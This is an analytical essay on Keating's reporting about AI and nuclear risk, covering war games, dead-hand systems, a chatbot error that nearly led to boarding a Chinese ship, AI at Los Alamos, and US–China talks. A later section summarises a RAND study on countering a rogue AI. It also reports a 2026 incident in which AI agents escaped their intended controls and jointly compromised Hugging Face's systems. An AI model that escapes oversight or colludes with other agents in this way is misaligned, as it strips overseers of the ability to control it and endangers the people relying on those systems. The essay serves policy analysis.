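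Keating's interviewees describe how AI could lead to nuclear war even if humans make the decision to launch. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute imagines an American long-range strike on a Chinese target that fails at launch. An AI system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the coast, which is efficient but leaves China far less time to work out whether the incoming missile is nuclear. Rebecca Hersman worries that an enemy could feed false data to the AI systems that assess threats, or that deepfakes could mislead leaders directly. In James Acton's scenario, AI could raise the risk even when it works as intended. If it helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, he told Keating, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

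### The automated blockade

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, he can't swerve, so the other has to if they are to avoid a crash. Keating applies this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, following a 2019 paper by Michael Horowitz. President Kennedy could have told the Soviets that his ships would automatically fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade line, and that he could no longer stop them.

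The trick only works if the other side believes it. A driver can see the other driver throw a steering wheel out of the window, but the Soviets couldn't have inspected the ships' software, and Kennedy would have had good reason to keep a secret off switch. The ships might also have fired by mistake. Keating thinks a human commander might treat an ambiguous incident more cautiously than a machine would, and mentions the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the crisis. This is an awkward example, because the captain was human and, by the usual account, another officer had to talk him out of firing.

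Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The reasoning, according to an article in War on the Rocks, is that an enemy has less reason to test an opponent's nerve if the response is automatic. This is the best reason to doubt Keating's premise that no state will delegate a launch to AI, because a leader who dislikes giving up control might still see an advantage in it.

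A former STRATCOM commander gave Keating a reason to think the threat would backfire. Keating asked him how he would respond if North Korea fully automated its nuclear launches. He doubted that it would, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture, including in the targeting of North Korea. His view may be unusual, but an automated threat that deters an attack now could still lead to a more dangerous standoff later.

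### The Taiwan war game

In the Hoover game, Keating and his teammates played senior Chinese generals advising Xi Jinping. The United States had announced a missile package for Taiwan, China had responded with huge exercises, and an American carrier had arrived. A Chinese maritime militia had fired on an American helicopter. The commander of the Chinese strike force then asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area.

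The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would have about a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake when judging 20 possible threats. Keating's team turned it on in a mode that required a human order before firing. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of the crew and bringing the two countries close to war. All the groups that played kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became.

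Keating found it disconcerting that his team wanted the machine's help at all, but reassuring that nobody fully trusted it. He also noticed that the players saw automation itself as an escalation. These observations are useful for understanding how people reason under pressure, but the players were congressional staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room, so their choices are weak evidence of what Chinese generals would do.

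The game also can't show how often such a system would fail, because the malfunction was part of the scenario. Keating doesn't explain how a weapon that needed a human order fired without one, an important omission because a human in the loop should prevent exactly this failure. Repeated games can provide more evidence of how people behave. Another of Schneider's games, about a fast-moving nuclear conflict, has been played 115 times, with former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers among the players, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

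### The case for a dead hand

Like the researcher who told Keating that the United States should build a "dead hand", Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther publicly argued for one in 2019. They said newer missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to respond. Their precedent is Perimeter, the original Soviet dead hand, although by most accounts officers in a bunker had to take the last step.

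The best argument for such a system is that it could ease the time pressure Keating worries about. A president who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to see whether anything explodes instead of launching on a warning that may be false. The risk depends on the trigger, since a system that required nuclear explosions on home soil would have ignored the 1983 alarm, but one that acted on satellite data could have started a war. American submarines already provide much of the same assurance, and they don't need software to judge whether the president is dead or merely out of contact.

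Keating was probably too quick to accept the researcher's claim that designing such an AI takes no more trust than having nuclear weapons. A president can change course when something unexpected happens, but the designers of an automatic system have to anticipate it years in advance, which is much harder.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported an incident that resembles, on a small scale, the danger Keating describes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an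 AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials called off the operation when they found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

In his Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) contrasts this with the fear of AI that develops bad intentions of its own, stressing that the model was under direct human supervision. He goes much too far in writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. One of CNN's four anonymous sources did say that the report "almost started a war", but China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of nuclear attack.

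The incident still supports Keating on the main point. No machine had any authority to act, yet people nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Officers further along may not have known that a chatbot was involved, since they received an ordinary intelligence report. The incident also supports people who trust human checks, because officials found the error. They had time to find it because a navy can delay boarding a ship while someone looks at the cargo again, but during a missile warning they would have had minutes.

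## US–China rivalry, loss of control and the prospects for agreement

The scientists who maintain American nuclear warheads are also using AI. Keating describes their work in his Vox article on Los Alamos, which also contains his fullest discussion of AI as a national project.

### ChatGPT at Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3, a reasoning model, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory installed the model on a supercomputer called Venado. Scientists there and at the two other main nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, questioned it from their desktops, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it.

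The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since, so weapons scientists rely on supercomputers to work out whether an ageing warhead would still function. They calculate how its materials would behave under given conditions and check their methods against data from the old tests. Grider said they can give a simulated weapon any "disease" they want and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". One use of Venado is to study how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*.

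Supercomputers simulated nuclear explosions long before language models existed, and Keating is vaguer about what ChatGPT adds. He told Lawfare that scientists use it to interface with the machine and run experiments, which presumably includes writing code, setting up simulations and going through the results. This seems a safer job for a language model than advising a president, because physicists can compare a simulation with a thousand real explosions. But the old tests become a weaker check as designs change, and Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that AI might help redesign components to be safer and cheaper to make.

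Venado at first served many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network for weapons work, which cut off some other projects. Keating dates the move to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said in an announcement on 28 August that it happened "earlier this year".

The federal government wants to spread AI through all 17 national laboratories. Its $320 million Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The executive order announcing it called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

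### Bohr's factory

Keating makes his own comparison with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Niels Bohr had doubted that the United States could build an atomic bomb "without turning the whole country into a factory". When Bohr saw Los Alamos, he felt the Americans had "done just that". Most of the project took place elsewhere, at huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. Keating sees a parallel in today's data centres and their power needs. He told Anderson and colleagues that the country is again devoting enormous resources to a technology whose consequences "we don't really fully understand".

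The comparison may understate the scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion this year, according to the analyst Kyle Chan's written testimony to a House committee on China in April 2026. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money, so the four companies would spend around 20 times as much in a single year. Their planned spending is about 2,000 times the Genesis budget. The government isn't running this effort. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Keating that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

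Keating thinks people can overdo the nuclear analogy, because the technologies and circumstances are very different. Geoff Fairchild, Lang's deputy, pointed out to him that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days and that governments could tightly control uranium and plutonium, whereas much AI research happens in the open. This difference matters a lot for arms control, because inspectors can count warheads and weigh plutonium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. AI's closest equivalent to plutonium is probably the advanced chip, which is hard to make and whose sale to China the United States restricts.

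### The race with China

None of the articles in Keating's series is mainly about the US–China AI race. In the Los Alamos article, he mentions the potential for an "arms race" and reports that Lang thought it a mistake to describe AI as a weapon, or its development as an arms race with China in the role Germany had during the Manhattan Project. Lang preferred to see the project as a model for giving scientists from many fields a common goal.

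Many people in Washington take the AI race with China for granted. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) describes an "escalating race to dominate advances in artificial intelligence" in which Chinese developers have closed the gap. The American lead in frontier models is a matter of months, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, recommends "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure". His approach assumes the United States should keep competing hard while it negotiates.

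Chan is more doubtful. He writes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI" (AI with general human-level ability). Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) rejects the race framework as an oversimplification. American companies lead in large models and software, funded mostly by private money. China leads in physical AI, and its policymakers want a self-reliant chip industry.

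AI companies also have a commercial interest in the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang may still be right about China, but that interest is a reason to ask what winning would mean.

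The US and Chinese governments compete over chips and models, but a large lead may not make either of them safer. James Acton, for example, worries that a quick American victory in a war over Taiwan, won with the help of AI, could push China towards nuclear weapons. A close race is also dangerous, because developers who fear falling behind have less time to check whether they can control what they build.

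### The RAND study of a rogue AI

Keating's Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* is about what governments could do if control of an AI failed. It draws on *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper by Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND. Vermeer considers only the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or probably will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government.

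He examines three broad responses:

- releasing another AI to attack the rogue system or compete with it
- shutting down large parts of the internet
- detonating nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground

None of these options looks reliable. The second AI might escape control too. Keating compares it to the cane toads introduced to Australia to eat beetles, which did little to the beetles but a lot of harm to other species. An internet shutdown would disrupt services people need, and probably wouldn't be complete. The pulse might not stop the AI, and could cripple the power and communications people would need to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the pulse for an attack. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before any such crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

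He told Keating that "we have only bad options left to us", but his paper supports this only for the extreme case. He chose responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, an obvious step in a smaller incident, and he didn't assess what several governments could do together. The paper is therefore partly an argument for talking to China, since Beijing would be less likely to mistake an emergency measure for an attack if it had helped plan it.

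Vermeer thinks an extinction-level AI catastrophe is unlikely, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Keating that he broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions and was even more sceptical about using one AI to contain another.

### Whether nuclear weapons are the greater worry

Six months after that article, Keating told Lawfare that nuclear weapons are more worrying than AI, and that the tools that have prevented nuclear war for 80 years can still work in a world with AI. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the RAND paper. Deterrence works on leaders who fear for their lives and their countries. An AI with copies on computers around the world might have no such fears, and it would have no capital city to threaten. Vermeer doesn't assess whether anyone could deter or persuade a rogue AI, although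 he thinks a full strategy would probably include attempts to do so.

Keating began his remark with "when you talk about AI and nuclear weapons", so he may only have been ranking dangers within the nuclear field. His reporting supports that narrower claim fairly well, because nearly every route to nuclear war that he describes depends on people misusing or misunderstanding AI. It can't support ranking nuclear weapons above AI in general, since he has covered loss of control in much less depth.

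People who rank AI higher think that increasingly capable systems are dangerous in themselves, whoever controls the missiles. They gained some evidence in 2026, when AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Keating had noted in January that powerful AI runs across many computers, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so keeping AI under human control may require shutdowns that no person has to approve.

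On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained new models at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Philbrick, 2026, *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*). Coxon fears that an AI able to improve its own code could outgrow people's ability to control it. His resignation shows that at least one insider took this risk seriously enough to quit, but not that he is right. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence because it happened, although it was far smaller than anything in Vermeer's paper.

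Keating's reporting suggests in reply that AI could help cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent or escaping anyone's control. Slovic and Lin (2026) make the same case in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Biddle, writing about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice the real one, though "imaginary" is too strong after Hugging Face. The reply also shows only that today's AI is dangerous enough to worry about, and doesn't rule out future AI being much worse.

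The calm Keating found at Los Alamos is weaker evidence still. Fairchild told him he had no "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, and had never discussed one with colleagues. A reader of the article admits in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to not knowing what to conclude from this. That seems the right reaction. Physicists who put questions to a model on a closed network have little reason to fear losing control of it, and their experience is a poor guide to more capable agents with internet access.

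The disagreement affects what governments should negotiate. If the main danger is misuse, they can agree on rules for how armed forces use AI without restricting its development. If Coxon is right, they would also need to limit what companies build. So far, American and Chinese leaders have made the most progress on one narrow question about how AI is used.

### The Biden–Xi statement and the end of New START

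In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. The declaration covers only the final decision and leaves out early warning and decision support, which worry Keating more. It also doesn't define human control. Compliance would be hard to verify too, because a satellite can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer has questioned a computer's report.

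Keating hopes that agreement on human control could restart wider nuclear talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* says this ended nearly half a century of such treaties between the two countries, with no replacement in place. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits voluntarily for another year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no formal negotiations followed, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026).

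Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator for New START, told Keating she worries about getting out of the habit of nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators kept talking and got to know one another through good and bad periods in relations with Moscow, but they are now retiring or moving on. A new treaty would therefore need people who know how to negotiate one, as well as leaders who want it, and inexperienced negotiators would have to deal with AI in addition to the existing difficulties.

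They would also have to deal with China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. Two powers can both accept equal limits, but three may not find limits they can all accept. Suppose the United States and Russia have 1,550 warheads each, China has 1,000, and each country insists on matching the other two combined. The United States would want 2,550, Russia would then want 3,550, and so on. All three would be satisfied only if none of them had any warheads. A country doesn't need to match its rivals warhead for warhead if enough of its own would survive an attack, but governments don't always think that way.

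American experts drew opposite conclusions from this problem. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argued against extending the limits because the United States was likely to face two nuclear peers and Russia had broken at least nine arms control agreements under Putin. Gottemoeller said in FP4A's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026) that China's build-up was a reason to keep Russia limited for at least another year, since Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles. Trump wanted a better agreement that included China, but Chatham House warned that insisting on this could result in no limits at all, which is now the case.

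### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three meetings this year but have put little in writing. After the first, in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

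*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The fact sheet announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, although the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

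The incident channel could be useful, even though an agreement to exchange views doesn't limit anyone's weapons. If an automated Chinese ship fired on an American one by mistake, as in Keating's war game, Beijing could say so at once. Washington might not believe it, but would have heard an explanation before deciding how to respond. The same channel could carry a warning about a rogue AI, which would help with the coordination that Vermeer wants.

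The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI in November rests on an official's spoken account. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own remark and doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither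 government has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's broader version, a rule about any military decision, would forbid automatic naval guns, which neither navy is likely to give up. The narrower version, about launching major operations, would permit almost everything that worries Keating. People launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia, for example, and people prepared to board the Chinese ship.

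Keating's hope has partly come true since he spoke to Lawfare in July, because the United States and China have at least agreed to keep talking about AI. There is less sign that AI will lead them back to nuclear arms control. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the size of any country's arsenal, and Russia isn't part of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put in writing the understanding Bessent described.
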